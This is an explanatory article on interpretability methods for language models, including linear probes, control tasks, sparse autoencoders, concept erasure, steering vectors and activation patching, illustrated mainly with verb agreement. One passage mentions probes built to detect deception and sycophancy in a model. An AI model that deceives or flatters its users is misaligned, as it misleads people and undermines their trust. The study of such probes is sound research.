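Attribution to input positions can show that the word "keys" matters to the choice of verb, but not which information from the word the model uses. A common hypothesis is that the model represents a concept such as grammatical number as a direction, meaning a unit vector $u$ in embedding space. If so, the running vector $h$ at some position lies further along $u$ when the subject is plural than when it is singular, and a researcher can measure the concept with the dot product $h \cdot u$.

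There is some evidence that a single direction captures a good part of the difference a concept makes to a model's embeddings, but far from all of it. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (Amini, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) compared the vectors for Spanish nouns in pairs of sentences that differed only in the noun's gender or number. In a Spanish version of GPT-2, one or two directions accounted for more than half of the variation within pairs. In BERT and RoBERTa, the first direction accounted for close to 20%.

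### Fitting a direction to labelled examples

A linear probe estimates the probability of a label from a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$:

$$p(\text{plural} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps the sum to the range from 0 to 1. Training sets $w$ and $b$ to fit the labels, and the direction is $w$ divided by its length.

The difference of class means needs no training. One averages the vectors for each label and subtracts:

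$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{plural}} - \bar{h}_{\text{singular}}$$

To classify a new sentence, one projects its vector onto $d$ and checks which side of the midpoint the projection falls on. The two methods can give different directions, because a trained probe tilts away from the difference in means if that helps cancel out irrelevant variation. They still often classify equally well. For example, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that a difference of means matched a trained linear probe at separating true medical statements from false ones.

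The procedure is mostly the same for both:

1. Collect sentences and label each one for the property. Vary everything else as much as possible, so that plural subjects don't also come with longer sentences, for example.
2. Choose a layer and a position. For verb agreement, this could be the noun itself or the last token before the verb. If one tries every layer and keeps the best, the final test needs fresh data, since the best of 30 results will look good partly by luck.
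3. Run the model, record the vectors, and fit the direction on some of the sentences.
4. Measure accuracy on the other sentences, preferably ones with nouns that didn't appear in the fitting data.
5. Fit the same kind of probe to a control task with meaningless labels.
6. Restrict the probe's capacity, and keep the simplest version that loses little accuracy.

A probe's accuracy means little without a comparison. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, asks whether 87.8% would be high or low. That depends on the accuracy one could get by always guessing the most common label, or by probing simpler vectors such as static word embeddings.

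The control task addresses the worry that the probe has learned the property by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving each word a random label that stays the same in every context. There is no pattern to find, so the probe has to memorise which label goes with which word. They then compute selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the property} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

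Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, found that probes with high accuracy can have low selectivity. They trained BERT to judge the logical relation between two sentences, then probed it for the relation between matching words, such as the two subject nouns. Accuracy was close to 100% at every position except the special marker tokens, but selectivity was high only in the last few layers. They attribute this to vectors in the lower layers containing more information about which word is present, which lets a probe there memorise pairs of words. For words like "every" and "no", selectivity was near zero everywhere, because there are so few of them that a probe can easily memorise random labels, which makes the control uninformative.

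Selectivity has other limits. Belinkov notes that it's unclear how to build control tasks for properties of whole sentences. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task also depends on the network that supplies the vectors, so it doesn't measure only the probe's capacity.

Hewitt and Liang found that the default probes were much larger than necessary, since their hidden layers could be shrunk to ten dimensions with little loss of accuracy. Linear and bilinear probes were the most selective, although nonlinear probes predicted the grammatical links between words more accurately. Researchers disagree about which kind of probe to use. Belinkov reports an argument by Pimentel and colleagues for using the most complex probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information the vectors contain. That seems right for measuring information, but it is less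 helpful for finding a concept's direction, because a nonlinear probe doesn't provide one.

### When the context no longer gives the answer away

Testing a probe on held-out sentences doesn't show whether it relies on the property itself or on something correlated with it, because the correlation usually holds in those sentences too. For example, a sentence about giving birth probably has a feminine subject, so a probe can predict the gender correctly without using any grammatical information about the noun.

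Amini and colleagues tested for this with counterfactual sentences. They wrote a program that changes the gender or number of a noun and the words that must agree with it. "El programador talentoso" (the talented programmer, masculine) becomes "La programadora talentosa", and the rest of the sentence stays the same. The program also turns "the woman gave birth to 6 babies" into "the man gave birth to 6 babies", which is odd but grammatical.

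Probes that predicted the noun's gender from a vector for the whole sentence were over 90% accurate on the original data but only around 60% accurate once the test set included counterfactuals. Probes on the noun's own vector were nearly perfect on the original data but also lost some accuracy when counterfactuals were added. Training on counterfactuals recovered much of the loss, but a large gap remained.

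The drop may overstate how much the probes relied on context. A native speaker judged only 73 of 100 sampled counterfactuals to be accurate. The original data was also unbalanced by gender. In the larger of the two text collections, the training and development sentences had 1,029 masculine nouns and 203 feminine ones, so always answering "masculine" would have scored about 84% on them, which makes the original 90% less impressive. The same strategy scores 50% on a test set where every sentence has a counterpart of the other gender.

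Later papers have found similar failures well outside grammar. In the study of medical statements, the direction for truth still worked when the writing style or medical specialty changed, but it worked less well on other collections of questions. The probe's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, fell by 0.12 on one collection and by 0.21 on another.

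*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes predicting whether a model's answer is correct also transferred badly, especially for long answers. Linear probes trained and tested on the same dataset still did well, so the information was present in each dataset but its relationship to the vectors had changed. Giving the probe fewer irrelevant patterns to learn from may help. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) restricted probes for deception and sycophancy to a few directions that distinguish the personas a model can adopt, and these probes generalised better than ones trained on the full vectors.

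A difference of class means has the same weakness. Sentences with masculine nouns differ from sentences with feminine nouns in their topics as well, and $d$ contains all of those differences. Amini and colleagues instead average the difference within each pair:

$$d_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s}\big[h(s_{\text{masc}}) - h(s_{\text{fem}})\big]$$

Directions found this way agreed closely between the two text collections, while the plain differences agreed less well. The paired version estimates the causal effect of the noun's gender on the vector. It doesn't show that the vector's position along $d$ affects the output.

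### Information that the model doesn't use

Even a probe that passes all these tests may have found something that plays no part in the model's predictions. Geiger and colleagues prove this with a tiny network that adds three numbers, $i$, $j$ and $k$. It has three hidden units:

$$a_1 = i + j, \qquad a_2 = i + j + k, \qquad a_3 = k$$

$$\text{output} = 0 \cdot a_1 + 1 \cdot a_2 + 0 \cdot a_3$$

For the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. The first unit encodes $i + j$ perfectly and the third encodes $k$ perfectly. Setting the first unit to 9, or to 1,000, leaves the output at 6, because that unit's output weight is zero. A researcher who only probed the two units might wrongly conclude that the network adds two of the numbers and then adds the third. A better probe wouldn't prevent this mistake, because this one is already right every time, and it can't memorise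 anything because it just reads off the unit's value.

Geiger and colleagues chose these weights by hand, but trained networks also contain readable information that they have no reason to use. Belinkov describes an experiment in which he, Ravichander and Hovy trained models on data where every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the models' vectors.

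A model can also contain information that it needs but fail to use it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked at trials in which a language model chose the wrong answer from about 50 candidates. In one condition, a linear probe on the final layer picked out the correct answer 73.9% of the time, against roughly 2% for guessing. However, the probe was trained for this purpose and the model's output layer was not, so the failure may partly be that the information is in a form the output layer doesn't read.

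A position can also affect a model's answer when probes read the concept poorly there. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, changing the vectors at the objects' positions affected the answer, even though the count was hard to read from them. In the final layers, probes could read the count from those positions, but changing the vectors had no effect on the answer. These are vision models, so the pattern across layers may not hold in text models. Still, the result means that low probe accuracy is a bad reason to conclude that a position has no effect on the answer.

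To find out whether the model uses a direction, one has to remove it or add to it and see whether the output changes.

### Attributing an output to a direction

Before running such an experiment, one can estimate its result from the gradient. Let $\Delta h$ be the difference between the vector on the actual input and the vector on a reference input, such as "The key to the cabinet". The attribution to a unit direction $u$ is

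$$A_u = (\nabla_h F \cdot u)\,(\Delta h \cdot u)$$

The first factor is the slope of the output $F$ along $u$, and the second is how far the activation moved along $u$. Multiplying them is the same calculation as gradient times input, applied inside the network. The product estimates how much the output would fall if one moved the activation back to its reference value along $u$ without changing it in any other direction. The useless unit in the addition network gets a score of zero because the gradient there is zero.

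Suppose the vector has only two numbers, the change $\Delta h$ is (2, 1), and the gradient is (0.5, −1). Here are the attributions along the standard axes, and along axes rotated by 45 degrees:

| Direction | Change along it | Gradient along it | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 2 | 0.5 | +1 |
| $(0, 1)$ | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | 2.12 | −0.35 | −0.75 |
| $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0.71 | 1.06 | +0.75 |

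Each pair of scores adds up to 0, as would the scores for any other pair of perpendicular axes, because the total is always $\nabla_h F \cdot \Delta h = 0.5 \times 2 - 1 \times 1 = 0$. The individual scores depend on the choice of axes, and rotating the axes can give the first one any score from −1.25 to +1.25. If one axis points along the gradient, both scores are 0, so there are no opposing influences to explain.

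None of these scores is wrong. If $F$ is linear in this region, moving the activation back by 2 along the first standard axis lowers the output by 1, and moving it back by 2.12 along the first rotated axis raises the output by 0.75. The results differ because the interventions differ. But the scores alone don't establish that the model has one feature that raises the output and another that lowers it. That conclusion requires a reason to prefer one set of axes, and the residual stream's coordinates don't provide one because they have no special status.

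A labelled concept determines only one axis. If $u$ is the paired difference for grammatical number, the score for $u$ has a clear meaning, but the labels don't determine how to divide the rest of the change in the vector among other axes.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns directions from the data. The method assumes that a model represents a very large number of concepts, only a few of which are relevant to any one token. The autoencoder is therefore trained to find a large set of directions, called a dictionary, such that every activation is close to a sum of just a few of them.

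The network has two steps. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a list of coefficients $c$, most of which should be zero. The decoder then uses the coefficients to rebuild $h$:

$$c = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_k c_k\, d_k$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each $d_k$ is a direction in the model's embedding space, and people usually call the direction together with its coefficient a feature. Training minimises

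$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k |c_k|$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises large coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. Raising $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Training could reduce the second term without making more coefficients zero, by shrinking every coefficient and lengthening every $d_k$ to compensate, so designers fix the length of each $d_k$ at 1. The penalty also makes the coefficients smaller than they should be. A popular variant called TopK avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest coefficients.

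In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 Small, whose vectors have 768 numbers. The autoencoders' dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 directions, but on average only about 35 to 44 directions were active at a time.

The training uses no labels. Afterwards, a person or another language model looks at the texts on which a feature is active and describes what they have in common. This description is a hypothesis about the feature, and no term in the loss function makes the feature match it.

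Attribution works much as before, except that a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can't have perpendicular axes. One therefore uses the change in the feature's coefficient instead of a dot product:

$$A_k = (\nabla_h F \cdot d_k)\,\Delta c_k$$

These scores add up to the gradient times the change in the reconstruction $\hat{h}$. Whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct gets no score, even if the model uses it. Leask and colleagues use a version of this formula to find the features most relevant to a probe. Their output is the probe's score, so the gradient is the probe's weight vector.

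### Many dictionaries for one layer

If the autoencoder had found the model's own axes, a second autoencoder should find them too. Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes by finding each direction's nearest neighbour from the larger dictionary in the smaller one. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.7. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 (43%) had no match in the dictionary of 768. Lin and Liu (2026), who argue in a position paper that interpretability researchers should state their assumptions, put the share at about one third. One of the missing features was active on the phrase "make sure". Adding the unmatched features to the smaller autoencoder reduced its error by almost 10%, so they carried new information.

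A larger dictionary can, however, combine features that the model represents separately. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one could have nine, one for each combination, and use only one. The second solution is sparser, so it has a lower loss, even if the model itself represents colour and shape separately.

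Leask and colleagues found signs of this by training another autoencoder on the directions of a large dictionary. The new autoencoder broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. To check the descriptions, they gave GPT-4o-mini a feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature from five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time. The decomposition explained only about 55% of the variance in the directions.

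Dictionaries of the same size can differ too, if training starts from different random numbers. The estimates vary a lot:

- Leask and colleagues found that 94% of features matched between autoencoders of equal size on GPT-2.
- Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% did for a dictionary of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. TopK autoencoders were less consistent than those trained with the penalty above.
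- *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that about 64% of features were stable with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256.

A match is also a weaker result than it sounds. A cosine threshold of 0.7 allows angles of up to about 45.6 degrees, so the axes $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ in the example above would count as the same feature even though their attributions were +1 and −0.75.

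In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many features reappeared nearly every time, while a smaller group almost never did. Across runs, the directions of these unstable features still lay in much the same subspace (a smaller space inside the embedding space). The autoencoders used different axes for that subspace, which is the ambiguity of the two-dimensional example in more dimensions.

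*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that finding any true set of concepts requires stability, since a dictionary that changes with the seed can't be the true one every time. But a stable dictionary could still misdescribe the model, for example by consistently using one concept for "blue square" when the model represents "blue" and "square" separately.

There is still a good case for sparse autoencoders. They can find candidate concepts that nobody was looking for, whereas probes can only find concepts that someone has labeled. The unstable features also seem to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features from the reconstruction worsened the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were also more often about surface details such as word fragments. Researchers can train several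 autoencoders and keep the features that recur, or estimate stability from a single run, which *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* did with an AUROC of 0.869.

Many causal claims also don't need a unique dictionary. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a dictionary to decompose a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features. The features most aligned with the probe overlapped by only about 12% with those the model's answer was most sensitive to. Removing the features on both lists flipped the model's answer up to 27% of the time, compared with 6% for the same number of features found only on the probe's list and 1% for random features. Another dictionary would have divided the probe differently, but these are still measured effects of removing particular features.

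Paulo and Belrose, like Leask and colleagues, treat the dictionary as a practical tool. Leask and colleagues suggest trying several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. This seems reasonable for finding candidates to test, but it doesn't support claims about how many concepts a model has or which ones are basic.

### The "prophage" feature in Evo 2

A feature's label can go beyond what the examples behind it support. Evo 2 is a language model trained on DNA. Its developers trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations and found a feature, f/19746, associated with prophages, which are stretches of viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome. They reported prophage detection among the biological abilities Evo 2 had learned without labels.

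In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 verified prophages. In some genomes, it was active only in the prophages. In others, it produced a noisy signal throughout or was active in a few places unrelated to prophages.

They also turned the feature into a detector by smoothing its signal and grouping nearby activations. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance. The feature scored 0.636 on average, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's embeddings and about 0.79 for the best conventional tool. That is a strong result for a single feature that nobody trained to find prophages, but the feature is still far from being active only on prophages.

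The same classifier had scored 0.966 on a simpler test, where half of the DNA fragments came from viruses that infect bacteria and half from bacteria. Whole genomes contain far more bacterial DNA, including other mobile elements that resemble prophages. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed 305 regions that various DNA models had flagged outside the known prophages, and judged that 22 were probably viral and another 92 possibly viral. Most of the rest showed only weak signs of viral origin or looked like other kinds of mobile DNA. The review suggests two reasons for f/19746's apparent errors, although it didn't examine that feature separately. The feature may respond to something that prophages share with other mobile DNA, and the list of verified prophages may be incomplete.

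A few genomes with clean activations can't show whether the feature responds to prophages in general or to a kind of sequence common in these prophages. Distinguishing the two requires genomes chosen without regard to how well the feature performs on them, as in this benchmark, and sequences that share some properties of prophages but not others. Better detection would still be evidence only of association, because the benchmark doesn't test whether switching f/19746 off would change Evo 2's predictions of the next DNA base.

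## Removing or adding a direction to see whether the model uses it

One way to test whether a model uses grammatical number is to erase that information from its vectors, run the rest of the network, and see whether it chooses the wrong verb form more often. Another is to shift the vectors towards "plural" or "singular" and see whether the verb form changes to match. In both cases, the hard part is changing grammatical number without changing anything else.

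### Projecting out a direction

Let $v$ be a unit vector for grammatical number, fitted to labelled sentences. Subtracting the part of $h$ that lies along $v$ leaves a vector with no component in that direction:

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v = (I - vv^\top)\,h$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. If $h = (5, 0)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $v \cdot h = 3$ and $h' = (5, 0) - 3\,(0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, -2.4)$, whose dot product with $v$ is 0. The researcher replaces $h$ with $h'$ and runs the remaining layers.

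Setting the component along $v$ to 0 may give the later layers a value unlike any they normally receive. If the component averages 5 for plural subjects and 3 for singular ones, setting it to the midpoint, 4, for every sentence removes the same distinction with a much smaller change.

Removing one direction may also fail to remove the concept. Suppose the average plural and singular vectors differ by (2, 1), and a probe is trained and gives the direction (1, 0). Removing that direction leaves the averages differing by (0, 1), so a new probe can still separate plural from singular.

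### Amnesic probing

One solution is to keep going until no probe works. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used this procedure:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Project out the directions that the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and project out its directions too.
4. Stop when a new classifier does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.
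5. Give the projected vectors to the rest of the model and measure how much worse it does at its own task.

They applied this to BERT, whose task is to predict words from their context. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. The table shows how often BERT still predicted the right word:

| Property removed | Directions removed | Before | After | After removing random directions |
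|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of grammatical link | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The result for phrases is the most informative. When BERT could see the word in its input, a probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, but BERT predicted the word just as well without this information. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used it in an earlier layer. When they hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing the information lowered BERT's accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for removing random directions, so BERT may make slight use of it in that setting.

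Elazar and colleagues' result is weak evidence for their conclusion that BERT uses information about grammatical links. Removing that information meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and accuracy fell by 87 points. Removing 738 dimensions at random does almost as much damage, so only about five points of the drop are specific to grammatical links.

They also gave the model the correct label for the property and retrained the last step. For parts of speech, accuracy rose to 97.3%, so losing that one property could account for the damage. For grammatical links, it reached only 73.8%, which suggests that the projection had removed other useful information.

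### Erasing a concept in one step

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated projections with a formula. The formula is based on a theorem that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average vector. Equal averages are sufficient because a linear classifier's average score for a class is its score for that class's average vector. If the average vectors match, the average scores are the same for every class, and for the usual loss functions, variation around the average can't reduce the loss.

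The task is therefore to make the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. For a concept with two values, let $d$ be the difference between the class averages, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the vectors. If $\Sigma$ is invertible, the formula simplifies to

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot (h - \mu)}{w \cdot d}\; d, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1} d$$

The formula measures the concept along $w$, the direction that a least-squares probe would find, and corrects the vector along $d$. When the vector's entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $w$ and $d$ point the same way and the formula becomes an ordinary projection centred on the average. *MidSteer* (2026) proves this special case.

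Twenty rounds of repeated projection removed 360 dimensions from BERT's representations and still left some information about the 18 part-of-speech tags behind. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. The methods also led to different conclusions about where BERT uses this information. Repeated projection did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had only mild effects until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11.

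The LEACE paper also erased information about parts of speech from the input to every layer of several larger models. It fitted the erasure one layer at a time, because erasing a concept in one layer changes the vectors in all later ones. The prediction loss of LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. A cruder method, which ignores correlations between the numbers in the vector, raised the loss to 3.24. Using only the cruder method would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

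LEACE only guarantees that linear classifiers can't recover the erased property. Suppose every singular subject has the value 4 along some direction, and plural subjects have 3 or 5 equally often. The averages are equal, but any value other than 4 means "plural", and the later layers are nonlinear enough to use that. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that even a linear score can carry information when judged by how well it ranks examples.

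### Adding a direction

Adding a multiple of a direction is known as steering:

$$h' = h + a\,v$$

The experimenter chooses a layer and the token positions to change, then runs the same sentences at several values of $a$. The gap between the class averages gives a sensible scale for $a$. In the example above the gap is 2, so $a = -2$ moves an average plural sentence to the singular average. Values such as −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 would cover ordinary and exaggerated changes. If $v$ controls the verb, the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" should rise with $a$. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, measure steerability by the slope of the best-fitting line.

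Steering adds the same amount to every vector, whatever its starting value. Other methods set the concept to a chosen value. AlterRep, for example, runs the repeated projection described above, then moves each vector to the chosen side, "singular" or "plural", of every classifier it trained. Gradient-based methods change the vector step by step until a nonlinear probe gives the desired label.

### Completeness and selectivity

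An intervention on a concept should be complete, fully removing or changing the concept, and selective, leaving everything else alone. ("Selectivity" has a different meaning in the comparison with control tasks.) *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measured both properties for six methods.

The experiment used BERT and sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The interventions targeted the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and were supposed to leave the number of the other noun, "keys", unchanged. Each intervention was checked with separate probes, trained on different sentences chosen so that the two properties were independent.

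If the intervention is meant to make the subject plural, completeness is the probability that the checking probe then gives to "plural". If it is meant to remove number, the target is a probability of 0.5 for each value, and completeness is $1 - 2\,|p - 0.5|$. For example, if the probe still gives 0.8 to "singular", completeness is 0.4. Selectivity is 1 minus the change in the probe's output for the other noun, divided by the largest change possible. If that output falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the largest possible change is 0.8, a drop to 0, so selectivity is $1 - 0.2/0.8 = 0.75$.

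They combine the two scores with a harmonic mean, which they call reliability. An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but a reliability of 0. These are the results in BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable strength:

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Changes the value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
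| FGSM | Changes the value, gradient-based | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Changes the value, gradient-based | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Changes the value, gradient-based | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP (repeated projection) | Removes the concept | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the concept | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method did well on both completeness and selectivity. Making an intervention stronger generally raised its completeness but lowered its selectivity. Gradient-based methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12.

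The low scores for removal are partly due to how completeness is defined. Canby and colleagues point out that English has no sentence in which "boy" has no number, so the checking probes were never trained on a vector without number. About 70% of the subjects were singular, so a probe that found no information about number and gave singular a 70% probability would produce a completeness of only 0.6. But the removal methods scored about half of that, so they probably left some information in place.

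The effect on BERT's verbs is more convincing than the probe scores. BERT originally chose the right verb 98.6% of the time, but at most strengths AlterRep made it choose the wrong one almost every time. A model that was only damaged would still be right about half the time, or more often if it defaulted to the singular. We would expect consistently wrong answers from a model that uses this vector to determine the subject's grammatical number.

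### When two concepts overlap

Poor selectivity can follow from simple geometry. Let $v$ be the direction for grammatical number and $u$ the direction for whether the subject is alive, and suppose that their cosine is 0.6. Then

$$u = 0.6\,v + 0.8\,r$$

where $r$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $v$. Projecting out $v$ leaves $0.8\,r$, whose squared length is 0.64. Removing grammatical number has taken away 36% of the squared length of the other concept.

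Now suppose that the later layers don't use number but compute $u \cdot h$ to determine whether the subject is alive. For $h = u$, removing the number direction lowers the result from 1 to 0.64. Predictions that depend on this result may get worse, and a researcher who looked only at performance might wrongly conclude that the model uses number.

To keep $u \cdot h$ unchanged, one could remove only the part of $v$ that is perpendicular to $u$, but 36% of the squared length of $v$ would then remain. No projection can remove all of one direction and leave the other intact as long as the two overlap.

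Small overlaps also add up when many directions are removed. Removing 264 random directions from a 768-dimensional space removes, on average, about 34% of the squared length of any other direction. The amnesic probing experiment on parts of speech therefore probably removed much unrelated information, which is why its random control is so important.

### Controls

Several checks help to narrow down what caused a change in the output:

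- Random directions of equal size rule out the possibility that any change this large would have had the same effect. Removing an equal number of directions is only a rough match, because directions for a concept often carry more variation than random ones. It is better to match how far the vectors move as well.
- A dose-response curve rules out a lucky result at one strength. It also shows where the model starts to break down.
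- Unrelated tasks rule out general damage. If removing number affects verbs but not arithmetic, the model as a whole still works. The most useful tasks depend on concepts that overlap with the target.
- New data rules out a direction that only works for the nouns, topics or style of the sentences used to find it.
- A test in both directions rules out a simple preference for one answer. If any disturbance makes the model fall back on "is", then turning plural subjects into singular ones will seem to work, but the reverse will not.

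An intervention could pass all of these and still act through a closely related concept that nobody thought to test.

### How often steering works

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering in the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. On average, steering moved the answers in the intended direction, but it moved them the wrong way for about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% between sets. An unrelated vector would move answers the wrong way about half the time, so steering was close to useless for some behaviours.

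Written answers are a harder test, because the model has to show the concept and still make sense. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 150 concepts on 50 prompts with three small models. Success rates ranged from 10.7% to 23.2%, depending on the model and how they found the direction. These figures appear to average over every strength they tried, so a well-chosen strength would do better. As the strength increased, success rose and then fell, because weak steering left the concept out and strong steering produced nonsense. The best strength varied a lot between concepts and somewhat less between prompts. Steering toward surface features such as emojis or capital letters succeeded roughly half as often as steering toward behaviours such as giving a warning.

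The choice of steering strength makes results hard to compare. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) notes that a poor score at one fixed layer and strength may reflect that setting rather than a weak direction. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) warns that choosing the best strength for each concept can hide how sensitive the method is. Reporting both the score at a fixed setting and the score at the best strength for each concept would help.

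Whether steering appears to work also depends on the outcome measured. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at standard strengths. A strength of 8 almost always shifted the logit difference but often made the text incoherent or off topic.

Steerability is partly predictable. Bhattarai and Alhanai divided the squared distance between the two class averages by the variation within the classes. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability. In artificial data where they knew the true direction, the ratio also closely tracked how well the difference in averages recovered it. This suggests that steering often fails because the estimated direction is poor. Bhattarai and Alhanai note that they have only shown a correlation, and that the model may not use the separation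 they measured.

### Control without use

Even perfectly reliable steering with a direction would not show that the model uses that direction in its own computation. In the last layer, the model multiplies its vector by one row of weights to get the logit for "are" and by another to get the logit for "is". Adding the "are" row minus the "is" row to the vector raises the logit for "are" relative to "is" for every sentence, even in an untrained network that has not learned grammatical number.

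The same can happen deeper in a network. Suppose the output is $h_1 + h_2$, and $h_2$ is 0 on every real input. Adding 5 to $h_2$ raises the output by 5, and adding 10 raises it by 10. The dose-response curve is perfect, but all the variation in output across real inputs comes from $h_1$.

Removing the direction would expose this case, because setting $h_2$ to 0 changes nothing. But removal can miss a direction the model uses if a second pathway carries the same information. When adding a direction, removing it, and running the controls all give the expected results, it is reasonable to think that the model uses something along that direction, though it may not be the concept in the label.

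Braun and colleagues computed steering vectors for the same questions using seven kinds of prompt. The vectors worked about equally well, but the cosine between them ranged from 0.07 (almost perpendicular) to 0.86. If such different directions give similar control, successful steering doesn't show which one the model uses.

### When control is enough

For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether the model normally uses the direction. Someone who wants a model to write more cheerful reviews can steer it, read the reviews and keep the setting that works best. Joshi and colleagues describe a movement called pragmatic interpretability, which favours progress on measurable goals over explanations of how a model works. They accept that its methods can produce impressive results.

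This seems right when the target behaviour can be tested directly, under the conditions in which the model will run. The control must also be reliable, and it often isn't. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), the aim was to produce training examples for safety classifiers, so only the usefulness of the text mattered. Around 30% of runs achieved high performance, and more steering consistently made the responses less varied.

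Understanding the mechanism matters most when conditions change. The LEACE paper reports an experiment that erased gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, which a classifier then used to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while a measure of the gap in the classifier's accuracy between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The erasure worked well as a way to control the classifier's behavior, but retraining the classifier on the erased vectors raised the gap to 0.158.

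## Patching activations to find the components that carry an effect

Activation patching takes what a component, such as an attention head, computed on one input and copies it into the model's run on another input. Steering changes a vector along a direction the researcher has chosen, but patching doesn't require the researcher to know which direction carries the concept. The copied activation is also one that the component actually produces on some input.

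### The procedure

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the usual steps. For verb agreement, they would look like this:

1. Choose a clean input, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted input that differs in the feature under study. "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet" differ in number.
2. Choose a metric, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".
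3. Run the model on both inputs, and record the activations and the metric.
4. Run one of the inputs again, but replace one component's activation with its activation from the other run. Let the later layers recompute.
5. Compare the metric with its value in the unpatched run.
6. Repeat for each component, and average over many pairs of inputs.

The corrupted input determines what the experiment can find. Suppose the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation finds components that process the language. Neither finds components that do the same thing on both inputs, such as those that signal that the answer is a place, even if the model needs them to answer.

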